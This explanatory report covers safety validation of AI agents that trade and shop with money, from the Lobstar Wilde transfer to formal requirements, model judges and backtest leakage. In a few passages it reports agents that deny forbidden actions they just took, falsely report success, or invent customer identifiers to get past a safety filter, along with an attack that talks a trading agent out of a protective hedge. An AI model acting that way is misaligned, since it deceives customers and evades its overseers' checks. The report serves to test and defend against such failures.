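# Safety validation of software agents that trade and transact under uncertainty

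## Agents that act with money, and what it means to validate them

Safety validation means testing whether a system behaves safely in the conditions where people will use it. Engineers developed many of its methods for aircraft and self-driving cars, and those methods are now also applied to software agents that place trades, buy goods and move money for their users. An agent here is software that observes, decides and acts through tools such as an order or payment interface, usually with a language model making the decisions. Its errors lose money, while a car's can kill people, but the testing problem is similar because the worst failures are rare and the conditions in use always differ somewhat from those in testing.

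### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on the social network X a small cryptocurrency tip, but instead sent its entire holding of one token, worth about a quarter of a million dollars. The bot had gone live three days earlier. The personal-finance site Finder and the OECD's incident record, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), both attribute the error to a misread instruction. The bot's developer, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gives a different and far more detailed account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash).

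Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading protocols. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent five percent of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged in its replies. Its session then crashed because one tool call had a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every later request that included the conversation. Pash had to start a new session. The agent kept its files, which included its personality and list of tools, but lost the conversation, which was the only record of the five percent allocation. The agent's software saves important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but a crash does not trigger this routine.

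The restarted agent read its old transcripts, as Pash had instructed, and resumed the habit. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It found 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the purchase it had just made, and sent them to the stranger.

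Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin* offers a rival explanation, that the bot should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash's version is the builder's own reconstruction, but it fits the facts better, since the transfer emptied the wallet of the token and a misplaced decimal point would have matched the full balance only by luck. The conflicting dollar figures reflect a change in price. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, the tokens were worth about $250,000 when sent and about $442,000 after the story had driven up the price. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes, but the market was so thin that the sale brought in only about $40,000.

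### What agents can trade and buy

Pash's bot was a hobby project. Within months, large companies were offering agents with similar powers to ordinary customers.

The US broker Robinhood was the first to support trading agents at scale. In May 2026 it let technically minded customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to outside tools. Robinhood (2026) reports that by late September customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and that those agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives this figure as 30 million transactions, which appears to be a mistake, since the tools include market data. About 200 uses per account per day is plausible for lookups but hardly plausible for trades.

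On 29 September the company announced agents inside its own app. A customer names the agent, picks a model and gives it instructions in plain English. Roberts reported that all roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, though the company promised access "soon" and to eligible US customers. The agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account. By default the customer must approve each trade, but can turn this requirement off. A planned feature, Loops, would run a standing instruction around the clock.

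The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase opened customer accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in June 2026. The German broker Scalable Capital followed. Finder compared Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found large differences in how much of a customer's money an agent can access. Coinbase confines the agent to a separate sub-account with caps on trade size, whereas Webull connects it to the customer's main brokerage account. The terms all make the customer bear the loss when an agent errs.

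Personal agents have begun to shop as well. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom in November. Muse can compare products after the user has closed the app, then pay through Link, Stripe's payment wallet, at more than a million businesses. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use card that covers only the approved purchase. TechCentral.ie's *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* reports that Amazon blocked Muse from completing orders, while Shopify agreed to open the checkouts of its online stores. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, gained a wallet for US customers on 13 November, and the company extended Dots to its Plus subscribers on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

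Both shopping agents stop before they pay. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each Muse purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. These stops may change, as Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Meta's executives conceded that people who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A test that covers only the agent and assumes a careful human approver may therefore overestimate how closely people will check purchases.

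### The loop, and an example agent

All these products run the same loop. The agent's software gathers account balances, prices, messages and the user's instructions, and passes them to the model as text. The model decides what to do and writes a request to use a tool. The surrounding code carries out the request by sending an order or a payment, then returns the result to the model as text for the next round.

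These agents differ from older automated investing tools because they decide how to carry out an instruction. A conventional robo-adviser asks a few questions, assigns the customer one of a few preset portfolios and rebalances it occasionally. In an example from The News International, a customer tells a language-model agent to cut exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide what counts as "dramatic" and "exposure", and which holdings to sell. It can make different decisions on two runs with the same instruction.

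The example from here on is an invented agent that manages a personal account of $20,000 and may place at most five orders a day, each for no more than $2,000. It may trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date, but only as spreads with a bounded loss. A trader who sells a call option promises to deliver shares at, say, $100 each, however high the market price goes, so the possible loss is unlimited. If the trader also buys a call at $105, the second option covers any further loss above that price. Each option is usually for 100 shares, so the worst loss is $500, less what the trader received for opening the position.

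How much testing such an agent needs depends heavily on how easily its mistakes can be undone, which varies across financial transactions. Link covers free returns on eligible Muse purchases, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). An agent that buys the wrong share can sell it, but only at the market price at the time. A blockchain transfer is final unless the recipient returns the money.

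If the owner can reverse a mistake cheaply, validation only has to show that someone will notice it in time and that the repair works, so monitoring after the event counts as protection. Monitoring after an irreversible action does not protect against that loss, so any safeguard has to work before the action, and the tests have to show that the *first* bad action is unlikely.

That is a much harder thing to show. At five orders a day and roughly 250 trading days a year, the example agent can place 1,250 orders annually. Suppose that one order in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one bad order in the year is then

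$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1250} \approx 0.71.$$

A bad order that costs a few dollars to reverse is a nuisance. If bad orders do lasting damage, the owner should expect such damage in most years, and keeping the yearly chance below one percent would require an error rate under about one in 124,000 orders. A tester who watches a hundred orders go through without trouble learns very little about whether the error rate is that low.

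### A frame from aircraft and cars

Engineers who test aircraft and cars face the same difficulty and have a common way of formulating the problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes it for systems in which software interacts with physical machinery. The same terms apply, with little change, to agents that handle money.

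| Term | Self-driving car | Example trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test: everything whose behaviour the test is about | The driving software and the vehicle | The model, its prompts, memory, tools and surrounding code |
| Environment: everything the system acts on or receives input from | Roads, other vehicles, pedestrians | Markets, data feeds, the broker's systems, other people and agents |
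| Disturbance: anything the environment does that the system does not choose | A pedestrian steps into the road | A price jump, a stale quote, a misleading message |
| Trajectory: one complete run, with its states, observations, disturbances and actions | A drive from start to finish | A trading day or a longer stretch of trading |
| Failure: a trajectory that violates a safety requirement | The car hits the pedestrian | The account ends up with an option position whose loss has no bound |

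Failure has to be judged over the whole trajectory because steps that look harmless can add up to harm. The example agent might open a proper spread in the morning and sell the half that limits the loss that afternoon. Both orders are small, and the second looks like an ordinary sale when checked alone, but together they leave the account with unlimited risk.

In the survey's notation, $x$ stands for a sequence of disturbances and $p(x)$ for how likely that sequence is in the real environment. With the system and the environment held fixed, a function $f$ turns each disturbance sequence into a trajectory $f(x)$. The safety requirement is $\psi$, and a failure is any $f(x)$ that does not satisfy it. Corso and colleagues sort the field into three tasks:

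- Falsification searches for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis searches, among all the sequences that make it fail, for the one with the highest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation asks how often a run would fail if disturbances came up as often as they do in use: $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$, the average of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

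A developer looking for something to fix needs only one example of a failure, but someone deciding whether to release the agent needs the probability of failure, or at least a bound on it.

The methods in the survey treat the system as a black box. The tester supplies disturbances and watches what happens, without reasoning about the internals. This suits language models, which have billions of parameters and are far too large for the techniques that can prove properties of small neural networks. The framework needs adjusting, though, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same $x$ can lead to different trajectories. A tester can treat the random draws as a further input and average over them too, which means running each scenario many times.

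The other adjustment concerns where a run begins. For an agent with a memory and an account, the scenario includes what the agent has stored and what it already owns. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the begging message, the strangers' gift of tokens days earlier and the owner's restart of the session were all disturbances, and none would have done harm alone. A tester who began every run with a fresh session and an empty wallet could have sent the bot thousands of begging messages and never seen the failure.

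### Validation, verification and profit

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. Corso and colleagues use "verification" to mean proving that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means making sure that it serves its purpose in the environment where it will operate. If a few lines of ordinary code enforce the $2,000 cap, an engineer can prove that no larger order will pass. But the owner presumably wanted the cap to keep one bad idea from ruining the account, and five $2,000 orders for the same share would still put half the account into that idea in a single day. An engineer can therefore verify the cap, but it still fails validation as protection against a bad day.

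Safety is also separate from profit. If the example agent follows its instructions, buys $2,000 of a share within every limit, and the share falls by a tenth, the owner loses $200 but the agent has not failed. An agent that breaks its cap has failed even if it makes money on the trade. Lobstar Wilde is an extreme case, because anyone judging the bot by its balance would have passed it. The publicity drove up trading in its token, and it earned a fee on every trade. By the evening its wallet held more than $300,000, up from $50,000 three days before, according to pashpashpash.

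Traders already measure profit, but a strategy can have an excellent record and still carry a rare risk of ruin. The standard example is selling options without a limit on the loss, which usually brings small gains. Safety requirements therefore have to rule out certain trajectories, however well the strategy performs on average.

### Known odds and unknown odds

An estimate of a failure probability depends on $p(x)$, which describes how likely each disturbance is. Some of the uncertainty is part of that description. For example, a tester who knows how often a price feed freezes cannot predict the next freeze, but can run enough simulations to estimate the resulting failure rate as precisely as computing time allows. Model uncertainty, by contrast, means that the tester does not know which description of the environment is right.

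Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption about market conditions. Suppose the example agent breaks its loss limit in one run in 10,000 when price movements resemble those of the past five calm years, and in one run in 100 when they resemble a crisis. A million runs under calm conditions would give a close estimate of the first rate but would not show which of the two markets the agent is about to enter. The News International reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has warned that models tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions such as geopolitical shocks and bursts of volatility.

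Corso and colleagues expect testers to build $p(x)$ from expert knowledge or from data. For an agent with money, both sources have gaps. Records of past markets contain little trading by language-model agents, because brokers have only recently admitted them on a large scale. Many of these agents run on the same few models and may react to the same news in the same way. People also respond to the agent. In the survey, the adversary is a tool the tester uses to choose difficult disturbances, and real pedestrians rarely try to get hit. But an agent that gives away money on a public account will attract real adversaries, who try one story after another until something works. The stranger with the sick uncle received about $40,000, and once that is public, the past frequency of begging messages is a poor guide to how many will arrive the next week.

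## Defining failure in terms a test can check

To estimate a failure probability, a tester needs the odds of each disturbance and a safety requirement precise enough to show whether a run failed. Engineers of physical systems write requirements as conditions on quantities they can measure over time. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. The patient's blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, because lower levels are immediately dangerous and higher ones damage the kidneys, eyes and nerves over time. Those limits come from medicine, but nobody has set equivalent limits for a personal brokerage account, so someone has to derive them from instructions such as "don't bet too much on one company".

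### From an instruction to a number

That instruction is meant to keep bad news about one company from doing lasting damage to the example agent's $20,000 account. The tester needs a quantity that tracks this harm, and a natural choice is exposure, the market value of the company's shares in the account plus the value of any unfilled buy orders. If exposure left out unfilled orders, an agent could send three orders in quick succession and pass the check each time.

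The owner decides the threshold, because testing can't determine how large a loss the owner would accept. At $4,000, the bankruptcy of one company would cost a fifth of the account. The requirement should cover the whole trading day. If the tester checks holdings only at the close, an agent that already holds $3,900 of one company's shares can buy another $2,000 at ten o'clock, sell it at three, and pass. The tester also states the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the requirement is supposed to hold, such as US-listed shares during regular hours.

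Even this short list leaves open when to check exposure. Suppose the agent holds $3,900 of a share and the price rises by five percent. Exposure is now $4,095, although the agent has done nothing. An owner who worries about the size of a possible loss will call that a failure and expect the agent to sell a little, while one who worries about the agent's decisions will prefer to check exposure only when it buys. Either is defensible, but the tester has to choose before the runs start, or they may end up choosing whichever version the agent passes.

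### Two requirements in signal temporal logic

Plain language can express all of this, but Corso and colleagues note that engineers often prefer a formal notation, which is less ambiguous and lets a computer evaluate each trajectory. For physical systems they commonly use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on numbers that change over time. Its basic unit is a comparison, such as "exposure is at most 4,000". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine comparisons, and further operators add time: $\square$ means "always" and $\lozenge$ means "eventually", with the time window as a subscript. In aviation, the rule that two aircraft must never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment becomes

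$$\square_{[0,\infty]}\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100).$$

A regular US trading day lasts 390 minutes. If $E$ is the exposure to one company, the first requirement for the example agent is

$$\varphi_1 = \square_{[0,390]}\,(E \le 4000).$$

The second requirement concerns orders that the agent has sent without hearing back. If the broker's reply gets lost, the agent may assume that the order failed, send it again and buy twice. It should find out within five minutes whether the broker filled, rejected or cancelled the order. For each order,

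$$\varphi_2 = \square_{[0,390]}\,(\text{unconfirmed} \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,5]}\,\text{resolved}),$$

where the arrow means "if ... then".

The five-minute deadline makes $\varphi_2$ testable. No recording could violate a rule that every order is resolved "eventually", because the reply might arrive after the recording ends. When every time window in a formula has an end, a finite recording is enough to decide it, as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) points out. The recording must be long enough to cover the deadline, so for an order sent in the last minute of trading, it must continue for five minutes after the close.

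### The robustness value

The robustness value, written $\rho$, measures how close a run came to the limit, which a pass or fail verdict does not. It is a signed distance to violation, positive when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. For $E \le 4000$, the margin at any moment is $4000 - E$. For "always", $\rho$ is the smallest margin in the window, and for "eventually" it is the largest. When "and" joins two requirements, $\rho$ is the smaller of their two values.

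Suppose the example agent buys a share twice in the morning, the price rises, and the agent sells some of its holding in the afternoon.

| Time | Exposure | Margin to $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $1,900 | $2,100 |
| 11:00 | $3,700 | $300 |
| 12:00 | $3,850 | $150 |
| 13:00 | $4,150 | −$150 |
| 14:00 | $3,600 | $400 |

The smallest margin gives $\rho = -150$, so the run failed by $150. If the tester had skipped the 13:00 reading, the result would have been +150 and the run would have passed.

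Search tools use the robustness value to measure progress toward a failure, so the units of each margin affect the search. Suppose that in another run the exposure margin is $150 and the slowest order came back after four minutes, one minute before its deadline. The combined robustness of the two requirements is 1, the smaller of the two margins. It would still be 1 if the exposure margin were $2,000, so a search guided by this number would not detect worsening exposure. Dividing each margin by its own threshold gives 0.0375 for exposure and 0.2 for the order, and exposure then determines the combined value. Corso and colleagues list differences in scale among the measure's known weaknesses and warn that testers may not know a variable's range in advance.

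### A loss that order size does not reveal

A precise formula is little help if it measures the wrong quantity. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, show this with a common options trade. A put is an option to sell, so whoever sold one must buy the 100 shares at the fixed price, even if they are worth far less. A trader who expects a share to hold its value sells a put at $100, buys another at $95 for protection, and keeps a net $1 per share. If the share becomes worthless, the trader has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95:

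$$(100 - 95 - 1) \times 100 = \$400.$$

Without the bought put, the trader is left with worthless shares:

$$(100 - 0 - 1) \times 100 = \$9{,}900.$$

The second figure keeps the $1 credit fixed. A trader who did not buy the $95 put would have collected somewhat more and so would lose slightly less.

For the example agent, $9,900 is half the account. A requirement on trade direction would not catch it, because both positions are bets that the share will not fall. A limit on order size would not catch it either, because one contract normally brings in a premium far below the $2,000 cap. Wang and Saxena note that earlier security research on trading agents asked whether an attacker could flip a decision from buy to sell. An attacker can do more damage by publishing claims that the protective put reduces returns. If the agent drops the put, the direction stays the same but the possible loss grows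 about 25-fold.

A requirement on maximum loss detects the change. The requirement is $\square\,(L \le 1000)$, where $L$ is the most that the account can lose on its options on one share. The full spread has a robustness of $600, and the uncovered put has −$8,900. Code can calculate $L$ exactly for options that expire on the same day, because a graph of profit against share price is straight except for bends at the options' fixed prices. The code calculates the profit at a share price of zero and at each bend, then checks the slope beyond the last bend. If the graph slopes downward there, the loss has no limit.

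The calculation has to cover the whole account after each order, because the agent may later sell the protective option, or that option may expire before the position it protects closes. Only four of the 22 systems in Wang and Saxena's survey that can place orders enforce a maximum loss before entering a position.

### Requirements that need judgement

Code can check a loss limit because the answer follows from recorded facts. Other requirements depend partly on judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two timestamps to check whether the disclosure was on time, but someone has to judge whether the conflict was material.

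Rhodes tested whether language models can distinguish requirements that code can check from those that need judgement. Four models labelled 832 conditions, and Rhodes measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was at least 0.92 on clear cases but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on text from FINRA and the EU's AI Act. On a set of operating rules for an AI agent, all four models assigned too many conditions to code. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 71 percent of the judgement calls to code, and a newer reasoning model wrongly assigned 92 percent. The reference labels for those rules also came from a model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the disagreement among the models does not depend on those labels.

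Rhodes suggests that such rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as one that records customer consent. If the agent fills in that field itself, the check doesn't show that the customer consented. Rhodes therefore accepts a coded check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write and its result changes when a tester alters them. For a trading agent, that means checking the broker's records instead of the agent's own log.

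Investment suitability is harder to test because competent advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a client, which depends on age, income, time horizon and need for cash as well as appetite for risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested for suitability without having to know the right answer. They gave GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and measured which facts predicted the recommendations. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. A tester can run a similar check by changing only the client's age or need for cash. If the advice never changes, it is unsuitable, but a change does not prove that the advice is good.

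Honest disclosure is also easier to test when the tester compares the agent's statements with records of its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined 287 runs in which banking agents broke a conduct rule. In 26 percent of them, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent carried out a forbidden credit withdrawal and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. A tester who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's scripted follow-up question may have invited some of these denials. For the broader label "misleading", the judges agreed with a human hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of at most 0.09.

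People or model judges assess the rest, and the evidence on the judges is mixed. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which presents a set of finance tests, found good agreement between model judges and three finance professionals, with kappa between 0.64 and 0.84. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found 78 percent agreement between a model judge and individual people on safety verdicts for short agent runs, compared with 80 percent between two people. A better judge could hardly improve on that, because people disagree about borderline runs.

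Model judges do worse when a fault lies in the relation between steps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judges could distinguish successful runs from runs that falsely reported success. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task description. They tended to treat a long series of tool calls as a sign that the work was done.

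*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a live agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. Part of the cause was the design of the checking process, which a better model would not have fixed. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, but its scoring form had no category for them and the gate did not read the scores.

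The agent's own explanation can also mislead a judge. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable, judging orders in *ReguSim*, a simulated market with compliance rules, accepted more invalid orders when it saw the trader's rationale and fewer when it had to check the rules explicitly. It is sensible to show the judge the account records first and ask it narrow questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) also recommends calibrating judges against experts and sending strong disagreements to a person, because averaging them hides the difficult cases.

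### How specifications go wrong

Writing the requirement down formally can introduce errors, and a verifier that works from a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language with valid syntax 96 percent of the time, but only 25 percent of the results had the right meaning. The review rates the certainty of the 25 percent figure as very low because it rests on a single benchmark.

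Newer models do better on a different task. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements into a simpler relative of STL, and the best was right on 83 percent of first attempts. One recurrent error was reversing an "if" statement. For example, the rule that the example agent may sell an option only if the account's maximum loss is bounded should become "if the agent sells, the loss is bounded", but a model may write "if the loss is bounded, the agent may sell". An "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the reversed version passes every run in which the loss is unbounded.

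Human review is weaker protection against faulty requirements than it seems. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of STL constraints would guarantee victory for a team in a simple game. Participants were right 45 percent of the time. When the constraints allowed a defeat, they were more often wrong than right, and their confidence barely depended on whether they were right. Testing the requirement on runs whose correct verdict is already known is more reliable. For example, if a run with an uncovered put passes the maximum-loss check, the formula is wrong.

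A correct formula may still miss some risks. If the example agent put $4,000 into each of five chip makers, every purchase would stay within the exposure limit, but the entire account would depend on one industry. An agent that stays within limits on single actions may also fail to complete its task safely. In an experiment described by Dantas and colleagues, a filter blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than five percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Only one study, on two open-weight models, has measured this.

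Sometimes the fault lies in the instruction. Suppose the owner says "sell half my shares if the price drops ten percent". The owner bought at $100, the price rose to $150, and it is now $135. The price is ten percent below its peak but 35 percent above what the owner paid, so whether the agent should sell depends on which price the owner meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context do not settle which actions the user wants. Shopping agents face the same problem. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes the request to return "the shirt I bought last week" when the user has bought several.

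A tester who plants such an ambiguity knows it is there and can check with code whether the agent asked before it acted. *AM-Bench* (2026) pairs each vague task with a fully specified version. Without the full version, a tester could not tell whether the agent failed because the instruction was vague or because the task was too hard. The benchmark also treats waiting for a necessary answer as potentially correct, even though the task remains unfinished.

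### The operating domain

The idea of an operating domain comes from driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including geography, time of day, surroundings and road type. A developer who claims safety only for motorways in daylight need not test the car on village streets at night, but must cover the important situations on motorways. Several standards now set out how to describe such a domain, including ISO 34503 from 2023, which *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites.

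*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI systems in general, and observes that nobody had extended the concept beyond driving. For agents that handle money, a domain might look like this:

| Condition | Example trading agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets or goods | US-listed shares; option spreads with bounded loss | Household goods; no medicines or gift cards |
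| Sums | $2,000 per order, five orders a day | $150 per purchase, $400 a month |
| Venues | One broker, one dedicated account | Named shops that accept free returns |
| Hours | Regular trading hours, except the last ten minutes | Any time, if the user can answer a question within a day |
| Market or shop state | Quotes under five seconds old; no trading halt | Item in stock; price within 10 percent of the user's figure |

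Each entry has to be something code can measure while the agent runs, such as the age of a quote, rather than a description like "normal market conditions."

Limiting a requirement to the domain also raises the earlier problem with "if" statements. A tester might write that if conditions are inside the domain, exposure stays below $4,000. Once quotes go stale, conditions are outside the domain, so the "if" part is false and the agent passes whatever it does. The tester therefore needs a second requirement for conditions outside the domain, such as that the agent sends no new orders.

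A self-driving car that leaves its domain can pull over and stop, but a trading agent that stops sending orders still holds positions that gain and lose value. If trading halts while it holds the spread from the earlier example, the owner still has at most $400 at risk. With the uncovered put, the owner could lose $9,900, and the agent could do nothing about it until trading resumed. The maximum-loss requirement therefore has to hold outside the domain too, so the agent must satisfy it before conditions change.

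## Backtests, simulators and other test environments

To check a requirement such as the $4,000 exposure limit, a tester has to run the agent, and the test environment determines which failures can appear. The table lists four common environments for an agent that handles money, from least to most realistic.

| Environment | What goes in | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
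| Backtest | Recorded prices and news; a program fills the orders | How the agent handles past crashes and rallies | How other traders would have reacted to its orders |
| Simulated tools and shops | Invented accounts, products, messages and errors | Responses to disturbances that are rare or dangerous in reality | Faults that depend on details the simulator gets wrong |
| Paper account | Live prices and news; simulated money | Trouble with stale data, outages and events nobody has seen before | Whether real orders would fill, and at what price |
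| Small live account | Live prices and news; a little real money | Real fills, fees, rejections and delays | How the agent behaves with the full sum |

Evidence also takes longer to collect further down the table. A tester can replay one bad week a thousand times in a backtest, but has to wait a full week to collect a week of evidence from a paper account.

### Leakage in backtests

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest from three periods of the US stock market. One is 2020, when a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. After every fifth market close, the agent receives prices, news and the state of its portfolio, and returns a list of orders. A program fills the orders at the next opening price and deducts trading costs. A tester could run the example agent in this backtest and calculate its exposure and maximum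 loss on every day of the crash.

A backtest result means little if the agent has information from after the decision it is making. Researchers call this leakage, or look-ahead, and worry about it mostly because knowing future prices makes an agent look more skilled than it is. Leakage also undermines safety tests, because an agent that knows about a crash in March can sell everything in February and hold cash through March, so the tester doesn't learn how it behaves when its portfolio is losing value.

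Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, which can leak future information to the agent. If a headline from 16:05 is paired with the closing price from 16:00, this five-minute leak lets the agent trade at a price that the news had not yet moved. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. Matched by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade on 2026 data. It lost 0.067 percent per trade when Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close.

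Calculated data can also contain information from the future. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of a five-day centred moving average, whose value for a Wednesday includes Thursday's and Friday's prices. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that an agent searching the web during a backtest may find pages updated after the simulated date.

With language models, filtering the test data cannot rule out leaks of future information, because the models' training data may cover the test period. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites research showing that some models can reproduce past S&P 500 prices exactly. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always choosing the more common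 direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the data are also consistent with zero correlation.

One remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that did this with prices from March to July 2025, and most agents did no better than buying and holding shares. But five months may contain no crash, and the crashes that a safety tester most wants to replay are old enough to be in every current model's training data. Wang therefore runs each test period twice, once with real names and once with disguised companies, dates and prices. A large difference between the two results suggests that the model recognises the period. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) also disguises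 its data, but does not claim that this removes the problem.

Leaks through the data are easier to find. Wang's check replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then reruns the backtest with the model's recorded replies. If even one byte of what the agent received up to that day changes, future data has leaked into the prompt. The choice of day matters because the agent decides only once a week. When Wang planted 48 leaks, the check caught all of them if the random data began right after a decision day, but with fixed days it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 period.

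With the leaks closed, none of 91 runs showed a statistically significant return beyond what general market movements and investment styles explained. But the agents did follow rules. An instruction to keep 30 percent in cash in uncertain markets lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. For safety, whether an agent follows its rules is probably the most useful thing to measure in a backtest. Measuring it takes several runs, because returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points between two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed.

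### The best of many tries

A backtest without leaks can still mislead if someone ran many and reports the best. Traders usually rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be somewhat higher or lower by luck. Suppose that the measured ratios of $N$ independent worthless strategies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, uses a standard approximation for the best ratio to expect among them:

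$$SR_0 \approx \sigma\,\bigl(0.423\,z(1-1/N) + 0.577\,z(1-1/(eN))\bigr).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average, that a fraction $p$ of results falls below, and $e$ is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the bracket comes to 2.53. Over a five-year backtest, $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45 on an annual scale, so the best of 100 worthless strategies should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.13. Over one year, the ratio should be about 2.5, which most investors would consider superb.

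The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this. It is roughly the level of confidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds $SR_0$, the figure that luck alone would produce:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S-SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 - aS + (k-1)S^2/4}{T-1}.$$

$\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. $S$ is the measured ratio per period, and $SR_0$ must also be per period. The standard error $s$ measures how far luck typically moves the ratio, and it shrinks as the number of periods $T$ grows. It also adjusts for lopsided returns ($a$, the skewness) and extreme returns ($k$, the kurtosis). This adjustment matters for strategies that sell options.

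Suppose the example agent's owner tries 100 instructions on five years of daily prices, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If it were the only instruction tried and its returns followed a bell curve, it would score above 0.999. As the best of 100, it scores about 0.80, below the usual standard of 0.95.

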